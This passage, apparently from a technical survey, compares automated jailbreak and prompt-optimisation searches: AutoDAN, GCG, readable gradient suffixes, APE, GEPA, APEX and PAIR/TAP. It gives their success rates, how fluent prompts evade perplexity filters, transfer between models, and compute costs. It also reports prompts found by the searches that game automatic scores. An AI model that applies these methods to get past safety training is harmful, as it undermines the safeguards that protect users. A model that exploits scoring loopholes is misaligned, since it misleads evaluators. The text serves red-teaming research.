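|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Phrases | 34% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| | GPT-4 | 34% | 88% | 95% | 92% |
| Guanaco 7B | Phrases | 36% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| | GPT-4 | 35% | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Phrases | 2% | 45% | 56% | 61% |
| | GPT-4 | 3% | 43% | 58% | 66% |

The methods differ clearly only on Llama 2, where the gap between AutoDAN-HGA and GCG is 15 points or more, too large to be chance with 520 requests. The word-level search adds five to seven points on Llama 2, but it slightly lowers the success rate on the other two models when GPT-4 judges success.

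The phrase list also decides when the search stops, so it is a weak judge of the outcome. Liu and colleagues compared the phrase list and GPT-4 with a majority vote of five people on 50 replies that GCG had obtained from Llama 2. The people found seven successes. The phrase list also found seven, but it agreed with the people on only 38 replies, so only one success appears in both counts. GPT-4 was more accurate, though it overcounted successes. It found twelve, and its 90% agreement with the people implies that these were their seven plus five more.

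Prompts bred on one model often worked on another. Those bred on Llama 2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna and 66% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 14% and 17% for GCG's suffixes. The human-written prompt alone succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna, so part of the transfer to Vicuna didn't depend on the search, but it succeeded on less than 1% of requests to GPT-3.5. Neither method succeeded on more than 1% of requests to GPT-4.

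The bred prompts also worked on some other requests. When Liu and colleagues tried each one on the next 20 requests in the list, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 28% on Llama 2, compared with 31% and 13% for GCG.

AutoDAN-HGA took an average of 715 seconds per request on one A100 processor, 22% less than GCG's 922. Both searches stop as soon as they succeed, so the difference partly reflects AutoDAN's higher success rate. GCG's time also depends heavily on the implementation. More than half of the GCG runs on Llama 2 failed and presumably used all 1,000 steps, which would put the average time per step below two seconds. Zhao and colleagues' timing for the same model on an A100 works out to about nine seconds per step.

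### Can gradients guide readable text?

Liu and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because they thought gradients were a poor guide to fluent prompts. In their view, the words of a jailbreak have no direct correlation with the gradient of the loss. GCG produces gibberish, which is consistent with that view, but the gibberish could also come from how GCG uses the gradient.

The left-to-right method of Zhu and colleagues helps to separate these explanations, because it uses gradients and still produces readable text. For each new position in the suffix, it gives every token in the vocabulary a rough score,

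w₁ × (gradient estimate for the target reply) + log p(token | text so far)

and shortlists the best 512. The second term is the language model's ordinary prediction of the next token, so words that fit the sentence stay on the list. The method then computes the exact score of each shortlisted token,

w₂ × log p(target reply) + log p(token | text so far)

and draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. It repeats both steps at that position until the same token comes out on top twice, and then moves on.

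Because the two terms are added, the attack term has more influence when the next word is less predictable. After "once upon a", nearly all the probability goes to "time", so the attack term can hardly change the choice. But many words fit about equally well after "she bought a", so the attack term determines which one is chosen.

On Vicuna 7B, Zhu and colleagues built suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 25 others, over five runs. The suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, below the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. They succeeded on 88% of the new requests, compared with 96% for GCG without a perplexity filter. With a suffix built on a single request, the left-to-right method succeeded on 78% of new requests and GCG on 44%.

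These results show that gradients can guide the search for readable text, though less well on harder targets. Against Llama 2, Zhu and colleagues had to put more weight on the attack, and success on new requests reached 35% at a perplexity of 769. With less weight, perplexity fell to about 200, but success fell to about 10%. They concede that genetic methods can attack Llama 2 successfully with readable prompts, which their gradient method could not yet do.

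They also note a drawback of the genetic methods, which need human-written jailbreaks to start from. The suffixes from their own method start from a random token, but some still ended up using familiar human tactics, such as setting the request in a fictional world.

### How much the starting prompt contributes

Liu and colleagues argue that starting from a human-written prompt makes the search feasible because it confines the search to a region where jailbreaks are known to exist. They tested this on Llama 2 by adding AutoDAN's parts one at a time.

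| Version | Success rate (phrases) | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, for comparison | 45% | 922 |
| Genetic algorithm from a plain instruction | 27% | 838 |
| + human-written jailbreak as the start | 42% | 767 |
| + rewriting by a language model | 56% | 723 |
| + word scores (AutoDAN-HGA) | 61% | 715 |

The human-written jailbreak and the rewriting each raise success by 14 points. Without the rewriting, AutoDAN doesn't beat GCG. Rewriting probably helps mostly by making the first population varied, since GPT-4 rewrites only one offspring in a hundred afterwards. In a separate test on 100 requests, success was 51% when a language model wrote the first population and 33% when it was made by swapping in dictionary synonyms.

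A person also wrote the plain instruction in the second row. It was about as long as the jailbreak and told the model to be an assistant that responds to every query. The experiment therefore compares a strong starting prompt with a weaker one, and doesn't show whether the search could work from random text.

The genetic algorithm can still make progress from a prompt that almost never succeeds. The original jailbreak worked on 2% of requests to Llama 2, and the full search reached 61%. Liu and colleagues had removed Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. They report that the algorithm does poorly when a strong system prompt is present, and compare the problem to a vanishing gradient. Selection needs some prompts to score better than others, so it can't improve the population if every variant does about equally badly.

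In later tests, AutoDAN's success rate depended heavily on the target model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a common test for such attacks in *HarmBench*. The HarmBench figures for Llama 2 7B, which *AutoDAN-Turbo* reprints, give AutoDAN a success rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for asking directly, 0.8% for a collection of human-written jailbreaks and 32.5% for GCG. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN and GCG both reached about 66%, and the human-written jailbreaks reached 39%. *HarmBench* also found that changing only the length of the replies that the judge saw could shift a success rate by up to 30%.

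The fall from 61% to 0.5% on Llama 2 is too large for the judge alone to explain. The requests also differed, and a system prompt may explain much of the rest, given what Liu and colleagues say about their own method. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured an average success rate of 3.8% for AutoDAN over four benchmarks on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, compared with 6.7% for the bare requests. Developers may by now have trained their models to recognise this style of role-play. If so, starting from a human-written prompt would keep the search among similar prompts, few of which still work.

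### Fluent prompts and perplexity filters

The best-supported claim is that fluent prompts get past perplexity filters. The human-written prompt had a perplexity of 23 under GPT-2. AutoDAN-HGA's prompts averaged between 39 and 54, depending on the target model, and GCG's averaged between 459 and 1,532. When Liu and colleagues added a filter with a threshold based on AdvBench requests, AutoDAN-HGA's success rate didn't drop on any of the three models, while GCG's fell from 45% to zero on Llama 2.

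On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded on 39% of requests behind the filter, whereas at most 1% of its prompts got through in the tests by Jain and colleagues. The filter in the AutoDAN tests was evidently lenient. Zhu and colleagues examined whether a stricter threshold would stop their own readable suffixes. To push the success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to reject more than 90% of ordinary user prompts.

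AutoDAN gets most of its fluency from the starting prompt, which leaves it open to a different defence. Zhu and colleagues point out that providers can block known jailbreaks because people post them online. A filter that recognises close rewritings of those prompts might also catch AutoDAN's output, but a perplexity threshold can't recognise such rewritings.

### What AutoDAN-Turbo and ForgeDAN changed

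AutoDAN discards its population after each request, while *AutoDAN-Turbo* keeps a library of strategies across requests. Each entry describes what made one prompt score higher than another. The program files the entry under a numerical summary of the target model's reply to the lower-scoring prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program gives the strategies that helped before to the model that writes the attacks.

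The method needs no human-written jailbreak to start from. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 36.6% of requests to Llama 2 7B and, with a larger model writing the attacks, on 88.5% of requests to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It succeeded on only 1.6% of requests to Claude 2.1. Before the final test, the method was run on the same 400 requests in five rounds, with up to 150 attempts at each request per round. But its success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets, so this earlier exposure accounts for little of the result.

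ForgeDAN (Cheng et al., 2025) is also an evolutionary search. It mutates prompts at the level of characters, words and sentences, to give the population more variety than AutoDAN's rewriting does, and requires each variant to stay close in meaning to the starting template. A prompt's fitness is how close in meaning the target model's reply is to the desired kind of reply. A language model then checks whether the target complied and whether the content is harmful, and a prompt succeeds only if both are true.

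ForgeDAN computes this fitness from text alone, so it works on services that don't return the model's probabilities. However, the target model has to generate a reply for every candidate, while AutoDAN scores a candidate in a single forward pass.

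## APE: asking a language model for candidate prompts

AutoDAN uses a language model to vary a jailbreak that a person wrote. APE gets all its candidates from a language model, and it needs only examples of the task, not a starting prompt.

### From examples to an instruction

A proposing model writes the instructions and the target model has to follow them, though the same model can do both jobs. Zhou and colleagues run the search in five steps:

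1. Put a few examples (five in the main tests) into a short text about someone who followed an instruction to turn each input into its output. The proposing model fills in the missing instruction. Repeat this until there are about 50 candidates.
2. Give the target model each candidate together with inputs from a random part of the training data, and score the answers.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores.
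4. Score the survivors on more data, or have the proposing model paraphrase them and go back to step 2 with the new versions.
5. Return the instruction that scores best on all the training data.

In step 1, a model that writes only from left to right can fill the gap only if it comes at the end of the text. Instructions usually come first, so Zhou and colleagues also used models that can fill a gap in the middle.

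The score in step 2 can be execution accuracy (the share of correct answers) or the log-probability of the correct output. Zhou and colleagues made execution accuracy the default because it predicted test accuracy better on their 24 tasks. They had expected the log-probability to be more useful when the candidates are poor, and that may still be true in a jailbreak search, where every candidate may fail at first.

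### Finding the instruction for antonyms

Suppose the proposing model receives "hot → cold", "early → late" and "full → empty", and generates the four instructions below. The program tests each one on "up", "buy", "tall" and "wet". Candidates with at least two right answers are then tested on "cheap", "noisy", "remember" and "arrive". The answers shown are made up for illustration.

| Candidate instruction | Right on first four | Right on next four |
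|---|---|---|
| Write the opposite of the word. | 4 | 3 |
| Write the word that often follows it after "and". | 2 | 0 |
| Put "not" in front of the word. | 0 | – |
| Write a word with the same meaning. | 0 | – |

The second instruction is a reasonable guess from "hot and cold", and also works for "up and down" and "buy and sell". It fails on "tall and dark", "wet and wild" and "cheap and cheerful". The first instruction loses a point because the target model answers "depart" for "arrive", but the listed answer is "leave". The search takes 24 calls to the target model, compared with 32 if every candidate were tested on all eight words.

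In the real test, APE also chose an instruction to give the opposite of the word, and the target model got 83% of the answers right using that instruction.

### Staged scoring

APE saves compute by dropping weak candidates early. Zhou and colleagues first score every candidate on a small subset of the training data. They then score the candidates above a threshold on a fresh subset and update their average scores. They repeat this until only a few candidates are left, and score those on the whole training set.

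Scoring 50 candidates on 100 examples each takes 5,000 calls. Scoring all 50 on ten examples, the 20 that pass on another 20, and the five that pass again on the remaining 70 takes 500 + 400 + 350 = 1,250 calls. The five finalists still have scores on all 100 examples.

This filter risks dropping a good candidate by bad luck. If an instruction must answer at least six of ten questions correctly to pass the first stage, one that is right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) object that Zhou and colleagues gave no theoretical or empirical justification for the filter.

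### How good the instructions were

The 24 tasks on which APE matched or beat the human-written instructions were short language exercises, such as forming plurals, translating words and picking the larger of two animals. The target model was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. With the best and worst quarters of the task scores left out, the average accuracy was 81% for APE and 75% for the human instructions. On every task, APE also beat an earlier method that used a model's proposed instruction without search or selection.

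APE beat the default human prompt on 13 of 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. It tied on four and lost on four. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average for APE's prompts works out to 22, compared with 16 for the human prompts. About a third of that gain comes from one task, counting objects, where the score rose from 2 to 44.

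"Human-level" here means as good as the instructions that came with the datasets. People had checked those 24 instructions for correctness, but APE chose its instructions by measuring how well the target model did with each candidate. A person who could test 50 wordings might also have improved on the dataset instructions.

The instructions APE finds are suited to the model used in the search. When Zhou and colleagues gave instructions found with InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, or vice versa, performance dropped sharply.

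### More candidates, more rounds or a larger proposer

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 4 to 128 on six tasks. Accuracy kept rising, but by less and less, and reached the human level at 64 candidates.

Paraphrasing the best candidates for further rounds added little. The average quality of the candidates improved for about three rounds and then levelled off, while the best instruction usually stayed the same. This may be because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it can fix clumsy wording but not a wrong guess about the task. The extra rounds helped slightly on tasks where APE had fallen short of the human instruction. Zhou and colleagues left them out of the default method.

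Larger proposing models wrote better candidates, and so did models trained to follow instructions. Every instruction from the largest InstructGPT model worked reasonably well on the plurals task, but half of its instructions were off-topic on a harder task, finding the words in a sentence that start with a given letter. Smaller models produced a few good instructions among many bad ones, and the selection step could pick out the good ones.

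Using small models to propose instructions made the whole search more expensive, even though the cheapest cost a fiftieth as much per token as the largest. Most of the money went on scoring, which always used the largest InstructGPT model and cost more for longer instructions. The small models' instructions tended to run to the 50-token limit, while the large models' instructions were short.

### Instructions that exploit the score

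The highest-scoring instruction in the rhyming task was to return the input with its first letter capitalised. It scored 100% because every word rhymes with itself, while an instruction to produce a rhyme scored 55%. Four of the five best candidates worked the same way. When Zhou and colleagues added examples of real rhymes to the prompt, those four fell to between 3% and 39%, and the instruction to produce a rhyme rose to 61%. At least one of APE's 24 successes therefore came from a loophole in the scoring.

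Something similar happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When APE searched for instructions that produce truthful answers, it found some that let the model decline to comment. With one of them, 95% of answers counted as true but only 22% as informative. A jailbreak search that relies on an automatic judge can likewise find prompts that score well without producing harmful answers.

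### Selecting prompts like slot machines

Shi and colleagues kept APE's proposed prompts but changed how the program divides its calls among them. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each prompt is a machine, and each call to the target model is one pull. The gambler usually tries to maximize total winnings, but a prompt search only needs to identify the best prompt within a fixed number of calls, which statisticians call fixed-budget best-arm identification.

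One solution is sequential halving, which splits the budget of calls into equal phases. In each phase, the program tests all remaining prompts equally often and then drops the worse half. With 30 prompts and 150 calls, there are five phases of 30 calls. Each prompt gets one call in the first phase, and the last two get 15 each in the final phase, for a total of about 28 each. An equal split would give every prompt five calls. The method is weakest at the first cut, which depends on a single answer per prompt.

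With this budget and GPT-3.5 as the target, sequential halving chose prompts that did 15% better on average than those chosen by testing every prompt equally. The advantage shrank as the budget grew and vanished at 30 calls per prompt, where every method found the best prompt. Shi and colleagues reported these results for 12 tasks of moderate difficulty, where careful selection matters most.

They also used text embeddings to share information between similar prompts. One version trains a small model on the results so far to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. With 150 calls, APE with equal testing averaged 59% accuracy on the 12 tasks, and this version averaged 72%. The baseline left out the staged scoring that Zhou and colleagues had already described for APE, so the comparison doesn't show how much a bandit method adds to it.

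Staged scoring is still in use. *MO-CAPO* (2026) tests each new prompt on one block of data after another and stops testing it once the prompts already kept are clearly better.

### GEPA and the cost of validation

APE gives its proposing model examples of the task but no information about why an instruction failed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supplies that information. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples, then gives a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. The model diagnoses the problems and rewrites the prompt.

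GEPA saves evaluations by first testing each new prompt on the same small batch as its parent. It runs the new prompt on the full validation set only if that prompt scores higher than its parent on the batch.

GEPA also varies which prompt it builds on, because always using the one with the best average can trap the search. It picks at random from the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation example, leaving out any that another prompt makes redundant. Prompts that lead on more examples are more likely to be picked. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best prompt.

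Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Over six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9 and GRPO raised it to 48.9, although GRPO did better on competition mathematics. They report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts (runs on one example). This counts only the rollouts until GEPA found its best prompt, and someone running the search can't know in advance when that will happen. On the instruction-following test IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, but the whole search used 3,593, about a seventh of GRPO's 24,000.

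GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which serves only to choose between prompts. Agrawal and colleagues suggest saving more rollouts by using a smaller validation set or a changing subset of it.

### APEX and the examples that tell prompts apart

*APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem. It estimates that selection often accounts for more than 90% of the total cost, and points out that many of these evaluations don't help to choose between an old and a new prompt, because both get the example right or both get it wrong.

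APEX sorts the examples by how recent prompts did on them, using up to five results for each. An example is Easy if all those prompts succeeded, Hard if they all failed, and Mixed otherwise. APEX tests each new prompt on only 100 examples, giving priority to the Mixed ones. It also stores earlier results so it doesn't have to rerun the old prompt on the same examples. APEX gives the rewriting model the failures on Mixed examples too, since an example that some recent prompt solved is probably solvable.

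Wang and colleagues gave every method 5,000 evaluation calls and averaged the results over three benchmarks. APEX improved on the starting prompt by 11.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.8 with Gemma 3 27B, compared with 5.2 and 3.9 for GEPA. The developers were testing their own method, but their breakdown on IFBench supports the explanation. Accuracy was 42.9% with random choice of examples in both stages, 50.2% with APEX's selection alone, and 52.3% with the full method. When the rewriting model received only Hard failures, accuracy was 30.3%, below the starting prompt's 38.5%.

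### When there are only a few hundred calls

GEPA's first validation pass alone can take several hundred calls, which is a serious problem on a small budget. When *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed each method 250 calls, GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs.

The paper's method, BudgetAPO, uses 16 calls to measure how much the starting prompt's score varies from example to example. If the standard deviation is σ, the average over s examples has a standard error of σ/√s. To target a standard error of 0.10, BudgetAPO uses s = (σ/0.10)² examples, with a minimum of ten and a maximum of 30. For a σ of 0.48, this gives 23. With two candidates per round, 250 calls allow 11 rounds at ten examples per candidate but only four rounds at 25.

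BudgetAPO returned the starting prompt in 13% of runs. Its average score over five models and seven benchmarks was 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for the best competing method and 59.0% for the starting prompt. The gain over the competing method is small, and again the method's own developers reported it.

BudgetAPO scores every candidate on the same examples, so no prompt scores higher just because its examples were easier. *HERO* (2026) likewise compares the current prompt with four candidates on the same 50 examples, and can then use two more batches of 50 where they are most useful.

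Reducing the work of scoring candidates does not reduce the time needed to write them. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), which optimises the software around an AI agent, cut the tokens used in one search by 80% by choosing its test tasks carefully, and the final score was about one point lower. The running time fell by only about half, from 22.2 to 11.5 hours, partly because proposing candidates took two to three hours regardless of the number of tests.

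### Searching for failures instead

A method like APE needs three changes before it can search for failures. First, the score must reward the failure, for example by using the log-probability of a chosen reply or a judge's rating. Second, because APE infers its instruction from correct outputs, the examples must instead show the unwanted behaviour, or the proposing model must work from earlier prompts and their scores. Third, the proposing model must be one that will write the candidates. A model with safety training may refuse, and each refusal wastes a call, so some researchers train a model specifically to write attacks.

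Agrawal and colleagues tried a harmless version that required changing only the score. They reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for an instruction that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The search added irrelevant trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins, and accuracy on 30 new problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the model hadn't necessarily become worse at mathematics.

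The best-known jailbreak attacks that use a language model to propose prompts are PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), both from 2023. In PAIR, one model writes a prompt, a judge scores the target model's reply, and the first model revises the prompt using the reply and the score. TAP explores several revisions at once and discards off-topic ones before they reach the target model, which saves queries. Both attacks need only text output from the target.

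APE and its successors save compute mostly by testing prompts on fewer examples. A jailbreak search for a single request has only one example, and measuring the same target loss twice gives no new information. The search therefore has to try fewer candidates or use less compute to evaluate each one, for instance by screening candidates with a smaller draft model. When one prompt has to work on many requests, the search can again save compute by testing it on fewer of them.

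## Where the computing cost falls

All four methods propose candidates, score them and keep the best, so one formula can describe their cost. Let T be the number of steps, P the cost of proposing the candidates for one step, B the number of candidates per step, c the cost of scoring one candidate, and V the cost of checking whether the search has succeeded. Then

total cost = T × (P + B × c) + V

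The unit can be seconds, dollars or FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a processor performs). Some programs check for success after every step so they can stop early. In that case, V goes inside the brackets and T is the number of steps before the search stops.

### The formula for each method

The table uses settings from published experiments. AutoPrompt's numbers of steps and candidates come from the 2023 comparison with GCG, because AutoPrompt's original experiments tested only 10 or 100 candidates per step. AutoDAN's population of 16 comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran HarmBench's implementation with its default settings.

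| | AutoPrompt | GCG | AutoDAN | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | A few trigger tokens | A 20-token suffix | Variants of a human-written prompt | Instructions in ordinary language |
| Proposer | Gradient at one position | Gradient at every position | Sentence swaps, synonyms, some rewriting by a model | A language model that sees examples |
| Score | Probability of the correct label | Target loss | Target loss | Share of correct answers, or log-probability |
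| Access needed | Weights | Weights | Probability of the chosen reply | Text output, or probabilities |
| Steps (T) | 500 | 500 | Up to 100 | 1 |
| Cost of proposing (P) | One forward and one backward pass per example | One forward and one backward pass | Almost nothing, plus a few rewritings | About 50 generated instructions |
| Candidates per step (B) | 512 | 512 | 16 | About 50 |
| Cost of scoring one (c) | One forward pass per example | One forward pass | One forward pass over a long prompt | One generated answer per example |
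| Check (V) | Accuracy on development data, every step | A generated reply, usually at the end | A generated reply, every step | Accuracy on test data, once |

For AutoPrompt and APE, c is the number of examples multiplied by the computation each one takes, because every candidate has to work on many examples. For APE, c also depends on the length of the answers. Zhao and colleagues timed APE at 432 seconds on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 187 seconds on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Answer length may explain much of the difference, because a word problem usually needs several lines of working and a multiple-choice question can need only a letter.

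### GCG's 256,000 scorings

A standard GCG run has 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so it scores 256,000 candidates for a single request. Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per step for Llama 2 7B on one A100 GPU. At that rate, the whole run takes about 1.3 hours.

Scoring accounts for nearly all of the computation in each step. A step takes the equivalent of 515 forward passes, of which scoring uses 512 and the proposal about three, or 0.6%.

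The cost also depends on the length of the text. Vicuna 7B has about as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, but a GCG step on Vicuna took only 4.8 seconds and used about half as many FLOPs as on Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Since the number of candidates was the same, the most likely reason is that the texts for Llama 2 were longer, perhaps because its chat format adds more standard wording around a request.

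### Estimating FLOPs from the number of parameters

*Claudini* estimates compute with a rule from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 research on how language models scale. For a model with N parameters, not counting the embedding tables, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token and a backward pass about 4N. The 2N comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs because training computes gradients for both the weights and the values passed between layers.

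A prompt search doesn't change the weights, so it can skip computing their gradients. If the software skips them, the backward pass takes only about 2N operations per token. This makes little difference for GCG, but for a method that spends nearly all its compute on gradients, the rule gives 6N per token when the true figure may be closer to 4N.

The rule can also be used to check published figures. Llama 2 7B has about 6.5 billion parameters outside its embedding tables, so a forward pass takes about 13 billion FLOPs per token. Zhao and colleagues report 202.3 trillion FLOPs for one GCG step. That is enough for about 30 tokens per candidate, which looks too low because the suffix alone has 20 tokens and the text also includes the request and the reply. Some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. If theirs did, the true length would be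 about 60 tokens, which is more plausible. FLOP counts from two papers can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

### Why 1,600 scorings are not 160 times cheaper

With 100 steps and 16 prompts, AutoDAN scores at most 1,600 candidates, 160 times fewer than GCG. Yet when Kim and colleagues ran both with these settings against Gemma 3 1B on one RTX A6000 processor, AutoDAN took about ten minutes per request and GCG about five. GCG could stop early once its loss fell to 0.05, but this can't explain the result. If scoring a candidate had taken the same time in both methods, the average GCG search would have had to stop by its second step to finish in half AutoDAN's time.

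One reason is that AutoDAN's prompts are much longer. Suppose GCG's request, suffix and reply total 60 tokens, and an AutoDAN text has 600. GCG then processes 15.4 million tokens per run and AutoDAN 0.96 million, so AutoDAN's advantage shrinks from a factor of 160 to 16.

AutoDAN also generates part of a reply after each step to check for refusal phrases. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each one. Llama 2 7B takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second. Each token therefore takes at least 7 milliseconds, and a 64-token reply takes more than 0.4 seconds. GCG scores its candidates in large batches, which takes only 18 milliseconds per candidate. Generating the reply takes more than 20 times as long as scoring one GCG candidate, even though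 both use about the same number of FLOPs.

The third reason is rewriting. At a rate of 1% per offspring, a population of 16 produces at most about 15 rewritings in 100 steps. That is few, but Kim and colleagues used Mistral 7B for the rewriting in their tests, a model about seven times the size of the target model. If rewriting a long prompt took ten seconds, 15 rewritings would account for a quarter of the ten minutes. In the original AutoDAN experiments, GPT-4 did the rewriting on OpenAI's servers, so that computation appears in the results only as waiting time.

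### Queries, FLOPs and time

Researchers report the cost of a search in at least five ways, and a method can look cheap in one and expensive in another.

The number of queries is how many times the search calls the target model. It matters most to an evaluator who pays for each call or faces a limit on calls. It doesn't account for the length of the prompts or the work of other models, such as the one that writes APE's instructions.

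FLOPs include both and don't depend on the hardware, so they are the fairest basis for comparing algorithms. *Claudini* gave each method 10¹⁷ FLOPs per search to find a suffix that makes a model output ten random tokens. Over five models, GCG reached an average loss of 4.43 and AutoPrompt 9.24, so GCG's advantage in the 2023 comparison also appears at equal compute. But FLOPs don't show how long a search takes. GCG's 202.3 trillion FLOPs in 9.2 seconds come to 22 trillion per second, about 7% of the 312 trillion an A100 can in theory do at 16-bit precision.

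Wall-clock time is how long the user waits. It depends on the processor, how well the program uses it, and what else is running, so times from different papers are hard to compare.

Time per step is wall-clock time divided by the number of steps. It is easy to measure and needs no judge, but it doesn't measure how much a step achieves. Papers also don't always make clear which time they mean. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 237.9 seconds per iteration for AutoDAN-HGA. At that rate, a search of 100 iterations would take 6.6 hours, but Liu and colleagues measured 715 seconds for a whole search on the same type of processor, so 237.9 seconds is more likely to be the time for one request.

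Evaluators usually care about time to success, but this is harder to define because some searches never succeed. Leaving those out would favor a method that solves only the easy requests. A better measure is the total time spent on all requests, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Liu and colleagues' average times for Llama 2 appear to include failed searches, so dividing them by the success rates gives about 20 minutes per success for AutoDAN-HGA and 34 for GCG. AutoDAN-HGA takes 22% less time than GCG per request and 42% less per success, provided that successes were counted correctly using the list of refusal phrases.

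### A faster step can mean a slower search

Suppose someone speeds up GCG by testing 64 candidates per step instead of 512, which cuts the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 1.4. GCG sometimes moves to a worse suffix, and this happens more often with fewer candidates. Suppose also that the loss has to fall by 6 before the attack works, and that it falls by an average of 0.05 per step with 512 candidates and 0.005 with 64. All of these numbers are invented except the 9.2 seconds.

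| | 512 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 9.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Steps to success | 120 | 1,200 |
| Candidates scored | 61,440 | 76,800 |
| Work, in forward passes | 61,800 | 80,400 |
| Time to success | 18 min | 28 min |

The smaller batch makes each step 6.6 times faster but the whole search 52% slower. With the usual limit of 500 steps, the smaller-batch version would stop after 12 minutes without success. A paper that reported only time per step would show a large speed-up, and the drawback would appear only as a lower attack success rate.

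Rewriting prompts with a language model adds computation to AutoDAN's steps, but Liu and colleagues found that it shortened the average search by about 6%, from 767 to 723 seconds. They attribute this to the more varied prompts, which succeed earlier and so end the search sooner.

### The ceiling on a partial speed-up

Most ways of making a search cheaper act on only one term of the formula. Suppose that this term takes up a fraction f of the original time, and that a new technique makes it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the new time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old one, and

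speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

The overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If scoring takes 90% of the time (f = 0.9) and becomes ten times faster (s = 10), the search becomes only 5.3 times faster. Even if scoring took no time, the search would be no more than ten times faster.

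For GCG, the law shows that scoring is the only term inside the brackets worth reducing. Removing the proposal would cut a step's FLOPs by 0.6%. Cutting the FLOPs for scoring by a factor of 10 would cut the step's total by a factor of 9.5, and eliminating them would cut it by a factor of 515/3, or about 172. The maximum speedup in time is probably lower, because a processor handles a single text less efficiently than a large batch. If the proposal takes 0.2 of the 9.2 seconds, the limit is a factor of 46.

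The maximum speedup from faster testing is much lower when writing the candidates takes longer. In *Task-CoEvolve*, writing them took two to three of the original 22.2 hours, so faster testing alone could have made the search at most 7 to 11 times faster.

The number of steps, T, multiplies the compute for both proposal and scoring, so a method that needs half as many steps halves both. If halving c also reduces the compute for scoring, the total compute for a GCG run falls almost fourfold.

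### Batching and memory

The candidates in one step don't depend on each other, so the program can score them in a batch. The processor then reads the weights from memory once for many texts instead of once for each. Batching is why GCG can score a candidate in 18 milliseconds. Dividing the batch among four processors would cut GCG's scoring time to a little over a quarter, but would hardly change the number of FLOPs or the rental cost.

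The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the candidate chosen in the previous step. AutoDAN scores only 16 candidates at a time, so extra processors help it less.

Memory limits the size of a batch. Besides the weights, the processor has to hold intermediate results for every token of every text, including the keys and values, the numbers through which earlier tokens affect later ones. For Llama 2 7B at 16-bit precision, the keys and values take about half a megabyte per token. 512 texts of 60 tokens therefore need 16 gigabytes, which fits easily on an A100 with 80 gigabytes. 512 texts of 600 tokens would need 161 gigabytes, so the program would have to process the batch in parts or discard each layer's keys and values after use. Splitting the batch doesn't change the result or the number of FLOPs, but very small parts leave some of the processor's capacity unused.

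### Reusing the unchanged beginning of a prompt

In a chat model, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If many prompts begin with the same text, the program can use prefix caching, which means processing that text once, storing its keys and values, and then processing only the rest of each prompt.

Reusing the computation for the tokens that all candidates share at the start suits GCG because the suffix comes after the request. If a text has 140 tokens of standing instructions, a request of 20 tokens, a suffix of 20 and a reply of 20, the first 160 tokens are the same for every candidate. The program then processes only 40 tokens per candidate instead of 200, and scoring takes a fifth of the FLOPs. Without the standing instructions, it processes 40 tokens instead of 60, which saves only a third. The program could also reuse the computation for the part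 of the suffix before the changed token, but the length of that part varies between candidates, which makes batching harder.

All candidates should share one stored copy of the keys and values for the beginning of the prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the keys and values of 160 tokens take up about 84 megabytes. Copying them for each of 512 candidates would take up 43 gigabytes.

AutoDAN gains much less from prefix caching, because its jailbreak prompt comes before the request. Changing a word in the prompt's first sentence changes the keys and values of every later token, so only the standing instructions can be reused. With APE, the program can store each instruction's keys and values once and reuse them for all the examples if the instruction comes first, but this saves little when the instruction is short. AutoPrompt's original experiments couldn't have used prefix caching, because in a masked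 model such as RoBERTa the calculation for each token depends on the tokens both before and after it, so changing one trigger token affects all the others.

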